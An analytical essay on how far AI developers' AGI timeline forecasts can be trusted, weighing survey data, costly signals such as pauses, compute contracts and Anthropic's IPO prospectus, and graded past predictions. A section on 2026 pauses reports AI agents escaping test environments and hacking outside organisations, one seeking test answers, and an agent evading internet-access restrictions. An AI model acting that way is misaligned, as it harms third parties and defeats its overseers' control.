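One success in nine is a poor record, but the count makes it look somewhat worse than it was. The predictions aren't a representative sample, and a company that repeats a wrong date five times can add five failures. The count also overrepresents failures because it stopped in 2022, when a prediction for 2015 would have come due but one for 2030 would not. Until a product exists, nobody can show that a forecast was too pessimistic.

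People who expect a technology to take a long time may also never publish a date. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of ten authors who write books about the year 2050, each expecting AI in a different decade of the century. Only those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, so collections of predictions will include only theirs. We therefore can't tell from the cultured meat count whether disinterested forecasters would have done much better than the companies.

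Progress in self-driving cars has been measured, but there is no similar count of forecasts about them. According to *Introducing LEAP* (2025), a report on the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, self-driving cars made 0.27% of US rideshare trips in the last quarter of 2024. Forecasts about them are hard to score because the technology arrived in some areas long before others. A company that had promised driverless taxis by 2024 could claim it was right because they ran in some places, while critics could cite the other 99.73% of trips. AGI forecasts may lead to similar disputes, especially when the companies making them never defined AGI.

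Judging by both industries, we should expect developers' dates to be too early, but it is much harder to tell by how much. The company Just was about two years late with a small and unprofitable version of its product, and a comparable delay would move AGI from 2030 to 2032. But cultured meat at supermarket prices was still years away when the count ended.

### Dates from people with less at stake

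People who don't profit from predicting that AGI will arrive soon give dates that differ by more than twenty years, largely because they are answering different questions.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th percentile of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person. It asked when more than half of its panel would agree that such a system exists. The typical expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, and their median year, on the same assumption, was 2047.

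News reports often quote 2050 without the condition. When the condition is included, the experts give AGI about a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%) and about a 20% chance by 2039. If we fill in the years between their answers evenly, their overall chance passes 50% in about 2057. These figures are rough because they combine medians from different questions. They still imply a chance well below 20% by 2030, under a definition that requires AI to beat professionals in every desk job.

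Metaculus, the forecasting website, gives much earlier dates and uses easier tests. According to Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*, its two main questions both require an AI to pass a Turing test and explain its choices. The easier question adds a university entrance exam, ambiguous sentences and video games, and the harder one adds expert-level questions, programming interviews and assembling a Lego set. In late July 2026, the site's users expected an AI to meet the easier criteria in August 2028 and the harder ones in October 2032.

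80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* explains that the harder question is a poor match for AGI. It requires robotic skill, which an AI could lack and still do most remote jobs. It also doesn't test long projects or original scientific thinking, so an AI could pass and still be unable to do most remote jobs. 80,000 Hours also thinks the forecasters are unusually interested in AI, so selection bias may affect their dates even though nobody pays them to expect AGI soon.

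| Who | When asked | What would arrive | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | Spring 2026 | AI better than the 90th percentile of professionals in every desk job | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| Superforecasters, same survey | Spring 2026 | Same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| Metaculus users, easier question | July 2026 | Turing test, entrance exam, video games | August 2028 |
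| Metaculus users, harder question | July 2026 | Turing test, expert questions, programming, Lego | October 2032 |
| AI researchers, AI Impacts | 2023 | Machines better and cheaper than workers at every task | 50% chance by 2047 |
| Economists, Karger and colleagues | October 2025 to February 2026 | "Rapid" scenario, including robots | 14.0% by 2030 |
| Superforecasters, same survey | October 2025 to February 2026 | Same | 12.6% by 2030 |

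These forecasts are compatible with Google DeepMind's claim that AGI by 2030 is plausible. A 14% chance is high enough to count as plausible, and the chance of an AGI that does only desk work should be higher, since it wouldn't need robots. The forecasts are much harder to reconcile with Anthropic's expectation of a "country of geniuses" by 2028. Either Anthropic knows something that these forecasters don't, or it is too optimistic.

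Independent forecasters can also be wrong. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for machines that could do every task was 2061, while the median for every occupation was 2138. The two questions mean nearly the same thing, so a gap of 77 years suggests that many respondents had no settled view. Alexander suspects that they were choosing a number of years that sounded reasonable. Such guesses aren't biased by money, but they contain very little information. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel may also have been too cautious, since by May 2026 one model had nearly reached the level on METR's tests that the panel's experts expected for the end of the year.

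If working for an AI company shortened people's forecasts, we would expect industry employees to give earlier dates than academics. *Introducing LEAP* found little sign of this. It compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists with one another on questions about AI progress, and found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, where chance alone would produce about 20. The typical panelist expected much slower progress than the heads of the leading AI companies did.

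This is some evidence against the idea that everyone in the industry talks up AI, but it is weak evidence about frontier developers. Only 20 of the 76 industry panelists worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so the average could hide a strong bias among them. Karger and colleagues had only 27 industry respondents and grouped them with policy specialists in most of their results. The findings are also compatible with the two-decade gap that AI Impacts found, because people's beliefs about AGI influence whether they go into AGI research, and many industry employees work on something else.

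A better test would compare the same people's forecasts before and after they joined a developer, or compare the forecasts of staff who own shares with those of staff who don't. It would need precise forecasts that people update over time. FutureSearch, which tracks researchers who have published at least two such forecasts, observes that most famous people in AI don't make specific predictions, and that those who do seldom update them.

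### What sceptics stand to gain

People who doubt that AGI is near can have interests too. Yann LeCun, who argues that language models won't lead to human-level intelligence, left Meta to found a company trying a different approach. Investors have more reason to back the company if he is right. Hanna and Bender wrote the book *The AI Con*. Gary Marcus has built much of his public reputation on criticising AI hype.

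A sceptical forecast can also do damage if it is wrong. In 2022 the research group Rethink Priorities predicted that cultured meat production would stay small until 2050. Manheim (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasts estimate limited cultured meat production through 2050"*, judged the forecast's methods sound but its framing too pessimistic, partly because it ignored luxury products. He worried that the forecast might have discouraged funding too early.

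The likelihood ratio works the same way for sceptics. Suppose a well-known critic would have a 95% chance of dismissing AGI by 2030 if it weren't coming by then and an 85% chance if it were. His dismissal should lower a reader's estimate from 20% to about 18%, a change as small as the increase produced by the company's boast. An author has far less money at stake than a company worth more than a trillion dollars, but someone who has spent years saying that AGI is distant may find it just as hard to change his mind.

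## Whether the companies act as if they believed their dates

Statements from either side barely change a reader's estimate, so it makes sense to look at what the companies do. Economists call an act a costly signal if someone who didn't hold the belief it expresses would lose too much by doing it. A man who tells his neighbours that he expects a flood gives them little evidence that he believes it, but if he sells his riverside house at a loss, they can be fairly sure he does.

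Most of the sacrifices that AI developers and their staff have made show that they believe AI is dangerous, which is different from believing that AGI will arrive by 2030. A company might fear that its present models will help criminals hack into hospitals' computers and still expect AGI in 2060, or it might expect AGI in 2028 and think it will be harmless. We can test belief in a date by asking, for each act, whether a company that privately expected AGI in 2045 would have done the same.

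### Beliefs that came before the money

In a blog post of December 2009, the year before he co-founded DeepMind, Shane Legg wrote that for ten years he had been predicting roughly human-level AI in about 2025. He still thought 2025 the most likely year, but his average estimate was 2028. He had no company to promote and little to gain from such a forecast, so it is strong evidence that one founder sincerely expected AGI in the 2020s. It isn't evidence that he was right, and he can't have based it on private evidence about how well large language models work, because he settled on his date long before anyone built one.

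Dario Amodei's sincerity is harder to judge because he already had a company to promote. In *The Making Of Dario Amodei*, a 2025 profile by Big Technology, he calls himself "one of the most bullish" about how fast AI will improve, and says he has spoken more forcefully as powerful systems have come closer. His call for export controls drew a public rebuke from Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, whose chips Anthropic needs. But the controls also handicap Anthropic's Chinese rivals, so even an executive who expected AGI in 2045 might have thought the quarrel worthwhile.

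### Staff who gave up money

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticise it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, risking shares that he told The New York Times were worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. OpenAI later withdrew the threat and he kept the shares, but he couldn't have counted on that when he refused.

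Kokotajlo's decision to risk his savings is unusually good evidence that he took his own forecast seriously. He thought there was an even chance of AGI by 2027. If he had expected it in 2045, he would have had two decades to change OpenAI from within and much less reason to take that risk. But his decision is evidence only of his own beliefs, not those of OpenAI's executives, whom he had stopped trusting.

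Jacob Coxon gave up less certain wealth when he left Anthropic in September 2026. He had joined earlier that year and his shares had not vested, so he lost what he would have earned by staying. He warned that AI could kill everyone, but his warning was more about the danger than the date. According to The State of AI, he also told The Wall Street Journal that Anthropic's safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors pressed ahead. That gives some support to the company's defenders, since a man who has just quit in protest has little reason to flatter his old employer.

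Reported resignations give a lopsided picture of what insiders think. An engineer who leaves OpenAI because they think AGI is thirty years away is unlikely to make the news.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work in the summer and autumn of 2026, after their models had hacked other organisations. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hindustan Times reports that they were looking for answers to the test. On August 18 OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until August 28. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

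In September OpenAI paused training and other work involving tools on its most capable models after an agent got past restrictions on its internet access. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters.

A company that expected AGI in 2045 would probably have done the same. An agent that breaks into someone else's computers exposes its maker to lawsuits, angry customers and new laws, however far off AGI is. The pauses are good evidence that the companies take danger seriously once it has appeared, but weak evidence that they believe their dates.

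The companies also gave up fairly little in some of the pauses. OpenAI's target for an automated researcher was about 19 months away in August, and two weeks is less than 3% of that. How much OpenAI loses by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra depends on how soon it can sell something better, and by late October thezvi was already looking ahead to version 6.2.

Anthropic's spending on safety is similarly ambiguous. The company said that in a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety work. That looks low for a company that believes AI amounting to a "country of geniuses" may be two years away and could be catastrophic. But safety research may need more people and less computing power than training does, and a company that thought the danger was decades away could have spent much less.

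### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic revised the policy in February 2026 and, according to Semafor, would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic had loosened the policy before. The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter protections at each higher level, and in 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the definition was still incomplete. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that its current one set capability thresholds for ASL-4. But it had not published the detailed warning-sign tests it had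 also promised.

These revisions are good evidence that Anthropic will give up a safety commitment when keeping it becomes burdensome, but poor evidence that it doesn't believe its dates. A company that doesn't expect AI to become too dangerous until 2045 can promise to stop at that point and enjoy the credit for twenty years without having to stop. A company that expects to reach the danger soon has a much more pressing reason to withdraw the promise. Pressure from rivals could explain the change equally well, so the revisions don't prove either that Anthropic expected AGI soon or that it didn't.

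### Offers to slow down together

Anthropic has since offered to slow down, but on conditions that may never be met. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 the company supported a pause only if several well-funded developers in several countries agreed to stop on the same terms. According to thezvi, Anthropic kept a similar condition in its prospectus, where it committed to admitting embedded evaluators but would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort.

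An insincere company could easily make this offer, since it doesn't have to do anything until rivals accept. A sincere one would probably attach the same condition. Suppose three developers are each two years from AGI, and one of them stops for a year. The other two still arrive on time, so the world gains no extra year to prepare and the most cautious company finishes last. Readers therefore can't use the condition to tell a company that fears AGI in 2028 from one that wants to look responsible.

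Gary Marcus dismissed the talk of slowing down as "pre-IPO marketing" because of its timing. Thezvi's reading of the prospectus, that Anthropic played down to investors how much it would give up for safety, gives Marcus some support. But Anthropic had publicly stated its condition for pausing months earlier, so it didn't promise the public a pause and then tell investors that none was coming. Even if Marcus is right about the motive, Anthropic could still expect transformative AI by 2028.

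A developer that wanted others to believe its offer to slow down could set up the means of enforcing it in advance. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself* describes frontier AI's dependence on enormous data centres as a complication for anyone trying to monitor or enforce a slowdown. A company could let inspectors measure how it uses its chips before its rivals agreed to do the same. Anthropic took a modest step of this kind when it promised, without waiting for anyone else, to admit evaluators.

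### How much computing power to buy

In February 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Amodei that a company expecting a country of geniuses within two years would presumably buy every chip it could. Amodei replied that Anthropic has to commit to computing power well before it knows its revenue. He said that it would go bankrupt if it agreed to spend $1 trillion a year from the end of 2027 and its revenue came to only $800 billion, and that being wrong about growth by a single year could be enough to ruin it.

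His arithmetic is sound. The shortfall in his example would be $200 billion a year, far more than Anthropic's cash reserves in June 2026. Even if its executives were 90% sure of their date, buying as if they were certain would carry a one in ten chance of destroying the company. Restraint is therefore compatible with a confident forecast as well as a doubtful one. But Anthropic's purchases fit its hedged forecasts better than its unhedged ones, such as its 2025 statement that powerful AI "will be built" by January 2029.

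Anthropic has still bought a great deal:

| Supplier | Commitment | Period |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 |
| Google | $111 billion | Part of a total that runs for seven to ten years |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Nscale and Lambda | Up to $86 billion | Into 2033 and 2034 |
| Microsoft | $31 billion | Part of the same total |

The figures for SpaceXAI and Amazon's dates come from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, and the others from the newspaper report that thezvi reproduces. Together the contracts come to about $458 billion, or between five and six years of revenue at October's run rate. Anthropic cannot cancel most of its computing commitments, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces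 AI’s promise and peril* puts the company's total spending commitments at over $500 billion, but thezvi puts those for computing alone at roughly $800 billion.

Anthropic's contract with SpaceXAI is the most revealing. Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, which it expects in December 2026. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or $5.6 billion a month, so the contract would take more than half of that. Anthropic wouldn't have signed if it expected growth to stall. The heavy spending also falls in 2027 and 2028, when Anthropic has said transformative AI will arrive. Its Amazon contract, by contrast, averages about $11 billion a year over a decade.

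But a company that expected AGI in 2045, and booming sales of coding tools until then, could have signed the same contracts. Anthropic's quarterly revenue had just grown by 45% in three months, and it can use the same chips to serve customers as to train models. Buyers also have a reason unrelated to AGI to prefer short contracts, because faster chips will soon be available. The purchases are therefore only moderate evidence that Anthropic believes its dates, though they are strong evidence that it is confident in its business.

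Anthropic's revenue projections give critics another argument. A company that expected to have powerful AI soon might be expected to forecast extraordinary revenue, but Thezvi considers the projections "in many ways" modest. Marcus, however, doesn't think there is "a chance in hell" that Anthropic will meet them. Amodei explains the modesty by saying that customers need time to adopt a technology after it exists. Powerful AI might design a drug in 2028, for example, but the drug would still have to go through trials before anyone could sell it. This explanation is reasonable, but it also means that disappointing revenue could never show that Anthropic had doubted its dates.

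### Who sold shares

An executive who was sure that AGI would soon multiply Anthropic's value would be reluctant to sell at $83 a share. Existing shareholders sold very little. The company sold about 956 million of the 980 million shares in the offering, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*, which leaves 24 million from existing holders, worth about $2 billion. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) values the seven founders' combined stakes at nearly $150 billion at the offer price, so even if the founders had sold all 24 million, they would have sold little more than 1% of their holdings.

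Not selling is weak evidence of belief in AGI, because they had other good reasons to wait. Insiders usually agree not to sell for some months after an IPO, and a founder who sells heavily during one frightens buyers. Anyone who expected strong demand would also have kept their shares, and the shares did open at $111.50, 34% above the offer price.

The founders also kept control of Anthropic. They jointly hold one special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, however many new shares the company issues. People who expected to run the most important technology in history within two years would want that power, but the founders of many ordinary technology companies have wanted it too.

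### What changes in a prospectus

Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares can sue if the registration statement, whose main part is the prospectus, is false or misleading about an important fact. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

In 1995, Congress made it safer for public companies to publish forecasts by creating a "safe harbour" for them. A company can usually rely on this protection if it identifies a statement as a forecast and adds meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. But Congress excluded forecasts made in connection with an initial public offering, so Anthropic didn't have this protection.

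The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it proves wrong. A company can still be liable if it didn't hold the opinion, or if it left out facts that made the basis for it misleading. Had Anthropic written in its prospectus that it expected powerful AI by 2028, disappointed shareholders could have demanded its internal forecasts to see whether its executives believed this and why. Executives who privately expected AGI in 2045 would have been reckless to write it, so a dated forecast in the prospectus would have been the best hard-to-fake signal of belief available to the company.

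Anthropic seems to have passed up the opportunity. The table compares its prospectus's wording, as journalists and thezvi report it, with what the company and Amodei have said elsewhere.

| Subject | Outside the prospectus | In the prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI | Matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines; expected in "late 2026 or early 2027" (March 2025) | "can exceed top human experts across nearly all cognitive domains"; no date reported |
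| AI that builds its successors | Could come sooner than most institutions are ready for, but not inevitable (June 2026) | Central to the business plan; no date reported |
| Agents out of control | Could be capable of taking over the internet within six to 12 months (Amodei, September 2026) | Could "take harmful actions independently and at scale"; no date reported |

If anything, the definition of powerful AI has become more demanding, since a system now has to exceed the best people in nearly every field. The Straits Times reports that the system would also run for weeks with little or no human help, much as in Anthropic's 2025 definition. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* includes both Amodei's warning about the internet and the undated version that investors received.

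The missing dates shouldn't lower our estimate of Anthropic's sincerity by much. Its lawyers would have wanted to remove a date even if every executive believed it, because a date would have invited lawsuits and the company could sell its shares without one. Rules on publicity before an IPO also discourage companies from making forecasts, but Amodei still gave his six-to-12-month forecast in September, after Anthropic had confidentially filed for its IPO.

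The warnings about catastrophe in Anthropic's prospectus are weak evidence for a different reason. Shareholders are far more likely to sue over a risk that a company left out than over one it needlessly included. This weakens The State of AI's argument that the warnings mean more in a prospectus because Anthropic can be held liable for what it writes there, whereas talking about extinction used to carry little risk and help its image. The list of risks also includes Amodei's reputation, as Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Anthropic even told investors that it "cannot assure" them its work will benefit humanity, which is its stated purpose, according to the Los Angeles Times.

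Anthropic came closest to forecasting rapid progress in its November amendment. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, the company told investors that it may soon reach its threshold for sharply accelerated AI-driven progress, and admitted that it had not always noticed such accelerations promptly. Yet it did not expect, for now, to be able to let Claude design and build new frontier models safely without meaningful human oversight. An executive who privately expected progress to stall would have been unwise to approve the first statement, so it is better evidence of sincerity than the same words in an essay. But it is hedged, and it concerns the pace of research, which a company could expect to quicken without expecting AGI by 2030.

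OpenAI doesn't plan to go public until 2027. It will then have to decide whether to repeat its target of an automated researcher by March 2028 in its prospectus. The safe harbour for forward-looking statements won't apply there, and people who buy the shares may be able to see within months whether OpenAI met the target.

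## How the developers' earlier forecasts turned out

Most of the dates developers have given for AGI are still in the future, but their executives have also made shorter-term forecasts about AI, and the deadlines for several of these have passed. Outsiders can use those forecasts to check the developers' judgement without access to unreleased models.

### The share of code that AI writes

On March 10, 2025, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, told the Council on Foreign Relations that he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" within three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all of it. He said people would still have to specify what a program should do and judge whether its design was secure.

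Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. If he meant everyone's, he was badly wrong. A study published in *Science* in January 2026 found that AI was writing about 29% of Python functions from American programmers on GitHub, a website for sharing code (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*). Microsoft had said in April 2025 that AI wrote about 30% of its code. The Information asked Claude to grade the forecast after six months, and Claude gave it an F, but a chatbot's reading of industry surveys is weak evidence.

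The forecast was more accurate at Anthropic itself. Seven months after Amodei made it, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that AI wrote about half of the lines added to the company's shared codebase. A minority of teams had reached 90%. Including single-use scripts, the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%. These estimates are rough because they came partly from private conversations with Anthropic's staff.

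Amodei still claimed success, telling Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of the company's code, Amodei said it was true on many teams but "not uniformly". Journalists reported the first answer. Redwood Research was more troubled by his failure to correct them than by the forecast. It concluded that his offhand remarks deserve little trust, even on a matter as simple as how much code AI writes, but it still trusted precise claims in Anthropic's system cards.

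The share of code written by AI kept rising. In January 2026, Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, said that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's code, while a spokesperson told Nolan it was 70% to 90%. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of merged code. Anthropic calls this figure conservative because its records have gaps and some of the remaining lines came from other software rather than people. Its leaders' estimate of "90% or more" includes scripts and experiments.

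By the measure most programmers would use, Anthropic was still reporting "more than 80%" eight months after the deadline for 90%. The forecast may have been nearly on time by the looser measure. Anthropic also hadn't reached "essentially all" by March 2026, although Amodei had only said that it might.

One miss of this size shouldn't change anyone's opinion of Amodei much. Redwood Research read his words as giving about a 65% chance of success within six months, and someone who says 65% should be wrong about a third of the time. A sceptic who gave the forecast an 80% chance of failing would have thought failure a little over twice as likely as Amodei did, since his implied figure was about 35%.

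The forecast would have been a poor guide to AGI even if it had come true on time. In the autumn of 2025, when AI was probably writing most of Anthropic's merged code, the company's staff reported that it made them only 20% to 40% faster, according to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. The gain can be small because writing code is only part of an engineer's work. If an engineer spends 40% of the week writing code, and AI instantly does nine tenths of that writing, the week's work takes 64% as long as before, which makes the engineer about 1.6 times as fast. Any time spent checking the AI's code would reduce the gain, and Anthropic says that human review has become a bottleneck.

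The amount of code is no better as a measure. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and METR (2026) suggests several reasons. AI may write more than twice as many lines as a person would for the same job, or it may produce a lot of low-stakes code worth only 5% to 20% as much as normal code. Researchers may also be generating code because they enjoy it, even though it does nothing for their research.

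### Agents, an intern and superintelligence

In January 2025, Sam Altman wrote that during the year "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and materially change what companies produce. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own. The New Yorker's *Why A.I. Didn't Transform Our Lives in 2025* (2025) also quotes Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, who said ChatGPT would do things that year such as fill in online forms and book restaurants. He later said there was "no question" that OpenAI would manage it.

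The writer and computer scientist Newport, in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, judged that agents had not lived up to such promises. They had become very good at programming, but no comparable product had appeared for other kinds of work. That October, Fortune (2025) reported that Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, also thought agents still needed a lot of work, though he found the models amazing.

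Altman's forecast is easier to satisfy than Newport's verdict suggests, because he said only that the first agents "may" arrive. Programming also counts as a job, and at Anthropic the amount of code each engineer merged began to climb in 2025, after four level years, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it. A software company could reasonably say that Altman was right, though a reader who had imagined agents in every accounts department would disagree.

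At a conference in Australia in 2026, Altman said he was "delighted" to have been wrong about AI causing a "jobs apocalypse", according to Newport.

OpenAI's forecast of an AI research intern is nominally the clearest success, since the company declared the intern finished on time in September 2026. But OpenAI chose the target, wrote the definition and made the measurements. A system could meet the definition while failing most tasks that take days, because it has to complete only some of them. This may be why the announcement is compatible with Naam's finding that OpenAI's models were reliable only on much shorter tasks.

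Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, has been much further off. In 2024 he said that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". Jessica Taylor, who wrote *The AI Timelines Scam* and grades AI predictions every year under the name jessicata, marked this one mostly false. In 2025 Musk said that superintelligence, which he defined as AI "smarter than any human at anything", might come that year and would otherwise come "next year for sure". Anthropic's share of AI-written code kept approaching Amodei's 90% after his deadline had passed, whereas Musk, within about a year, postponed his date by a year and became more certain of it.

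Some forecasts from inside the companies were right. Taylor's collection includes one from Julian Schrittwieser, an Anthropic researcher, who predicted in 2025 that models would work alone for full eight-hour days by mid-2026. METR put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about twelve hours.

| Forecast | Deadline | Outcome | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | June to September 2025 | About half of merged code at Anthropic in October 2025 | Redwood Research: not met; Amodei: "absolutely true" |
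| Amodei: AI "may" write essentially all code | March 2026 | More than 80% of merged code at Anthropic in May 2026 | Anthropic's own figures |
| Altman: first agents "may" join the workforce | End of 2025 | Good coding agents, little elsewhere | Newport: failed |
| OpenAI: automated research intern | September 2026 | Declared met | OpenAI |
| Musk: AI "probably" smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Did not happen | jessicata: mostly false |
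| Schrittwieser: models work alone for eight hours | Mid-2026 | About 12 hours, at 50% success | METR's measurements |

### Most outsiders were too slow

*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, October 2026) compares 18 months of progress with what various groups had expected. Todd found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders were the main group to be too optimistic, and only slightly. His rule of thumb is that when they said something would happen in six months, it tended to happen in six to 18 months. He argues roughly that executives, though usually a little early, might still be better guides than anyone else if everyone else is further off.

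Two of the tests Todd used were FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro, which uses problems from programming competitions. His forecasts for both were higher than most people's but still far too low.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
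| LiveCodeBench Pro | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: three hours by the end of 2026 | Three hours in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems | Over 1,000 AI researchers, surveyed in December 2024: about 2054 | OpenAI claimed one in September 2026; not yet formally validated |

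Todd thinks he went wrong partly because he expected progress to slow towards its pre-2024 pace. He also misjudged how test scores rise. If a model's score doubles from 2% to 4% and scores keep doubling, a model at 10% will next reach 20%. Someone who expects another two-point gain will predict only 12%.

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose panel includes Todd, similarly says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

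AI researchers have underestimated the speed of AI progress before. In 2016 a survey asked 352 of them when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, such as writing a high school history essay. Alexander found that, by 2023, they had predicted six milestones too early and six too late, so their errors didn't lean either way. A new panel answered the same questions in 2022, and nine of the milestones came sooner than it expected and none later. The panel had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming so soon. It expected an AI good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although an AI had beaten a former champion in 2019. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and met five milestones that the panel had put four to ten years away.

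Sceptics of the developers' dates have been wrong too. Redwood Research, which was right about Amodei's code forecast, extrapolated METR's trend in late 2025 and predicted a 50% time horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of three hours by the end of 2026. Models had reached both by spring 2026. Gary Marcus predicted that by the end of 2025 no AI system would pass more than four tasks on a list he had helped draw up, and Taylor judged him correct. But according to Todd, when Eric Schmidt predicted in July 2025 that AI would soon make great progress in mathematics, Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

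People who expected AGI soon predicted benchmark scores well. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, helped to analyse a survey of 421 forecasters, half of whom expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They predicted 88% on fixing real software bugs, where the best score was 80.9%, and 62% on cybersecurity, where it was 82%. Even this group greatly underestimated revenue, expecting OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, when the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

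### How *AI 2027* has held up

The best-known detailed forecast of rapid progress is *AI 2027*, a scenario that former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over more and more of AI research, and progress becomes explosive during 2027. Kokotajlo's team later compared the scenario with events and found that actual progress was at about 65% of the pace described, a figure they have since raised to about 75%. Todd cites a range of 70% to 90%, which he thinks makes *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of the period.

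At 75% of the predicted pace, an event the scenario placed in April 2027, two years after publication, would happen in December 2027. At 65%, it would happen in May 2028. That is a small error by the standards of AI forecasting. The scenario also underestimated revenue. In it, the largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

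The authors graded their own work, but they concluded that they had predicted faster progress than occurred, which suggests they weren't protecting their reputation. A greater problem is that the scenario's most important claim, that AI research will speed itself up enormously, has barely been tested. The early chapters describe steady improvement in AI agents, much as happened, but a forecast can be nearly right about 2026 and completely wrong about the acceleration on which the later chapters depend.

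There is also some doubt about what the authors were forecasting. Todd notes that the scenario showed the course of events they thought most likely, but their median dates were later. At publication, their rough median for an AI that could do all the coding work of a leading company's best engineer was 2028.

### Why scorers reach different verdicts

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives a much worse impression of the developers' forecasts than Todd does. By September 2026 the website had graded five forecasts and found that only one had come true, a prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It counted Amodei's forecast about code, Altman's about agents and Musk's about superhuman AI as misses.

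The choice of forecasts explains much of the difference. The site picks the "loudest" public predictions, and predictions that little will change seldom attract much attention. One of its four misses is an old claim that AI would make radiologists obsolete. The site has only five results, so adding Schrittwieser's forecast and OpenAI's intern forecast as successes would raise its rate from 20% to 43%.

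Taylor found that predictions about 2025 mostly overestimated AI, but her grades have the same weakness. She notes that people who expect AI to be impressive are more likely to make striking predictions about the next year.

Marking forecasts only as "hit" or "missed" also hides how far off they were. Aidan McLau, another forecaster in Taylor's collection, gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. The forecast was correctly marked false, but OpenAI claimed a solution with a different model about nine months after the deadline. The typical AI researcher had not expected one until the 2050s. If the solution holds up, McLau's forecast was far more useful than the typical researcher's, even though it failed.

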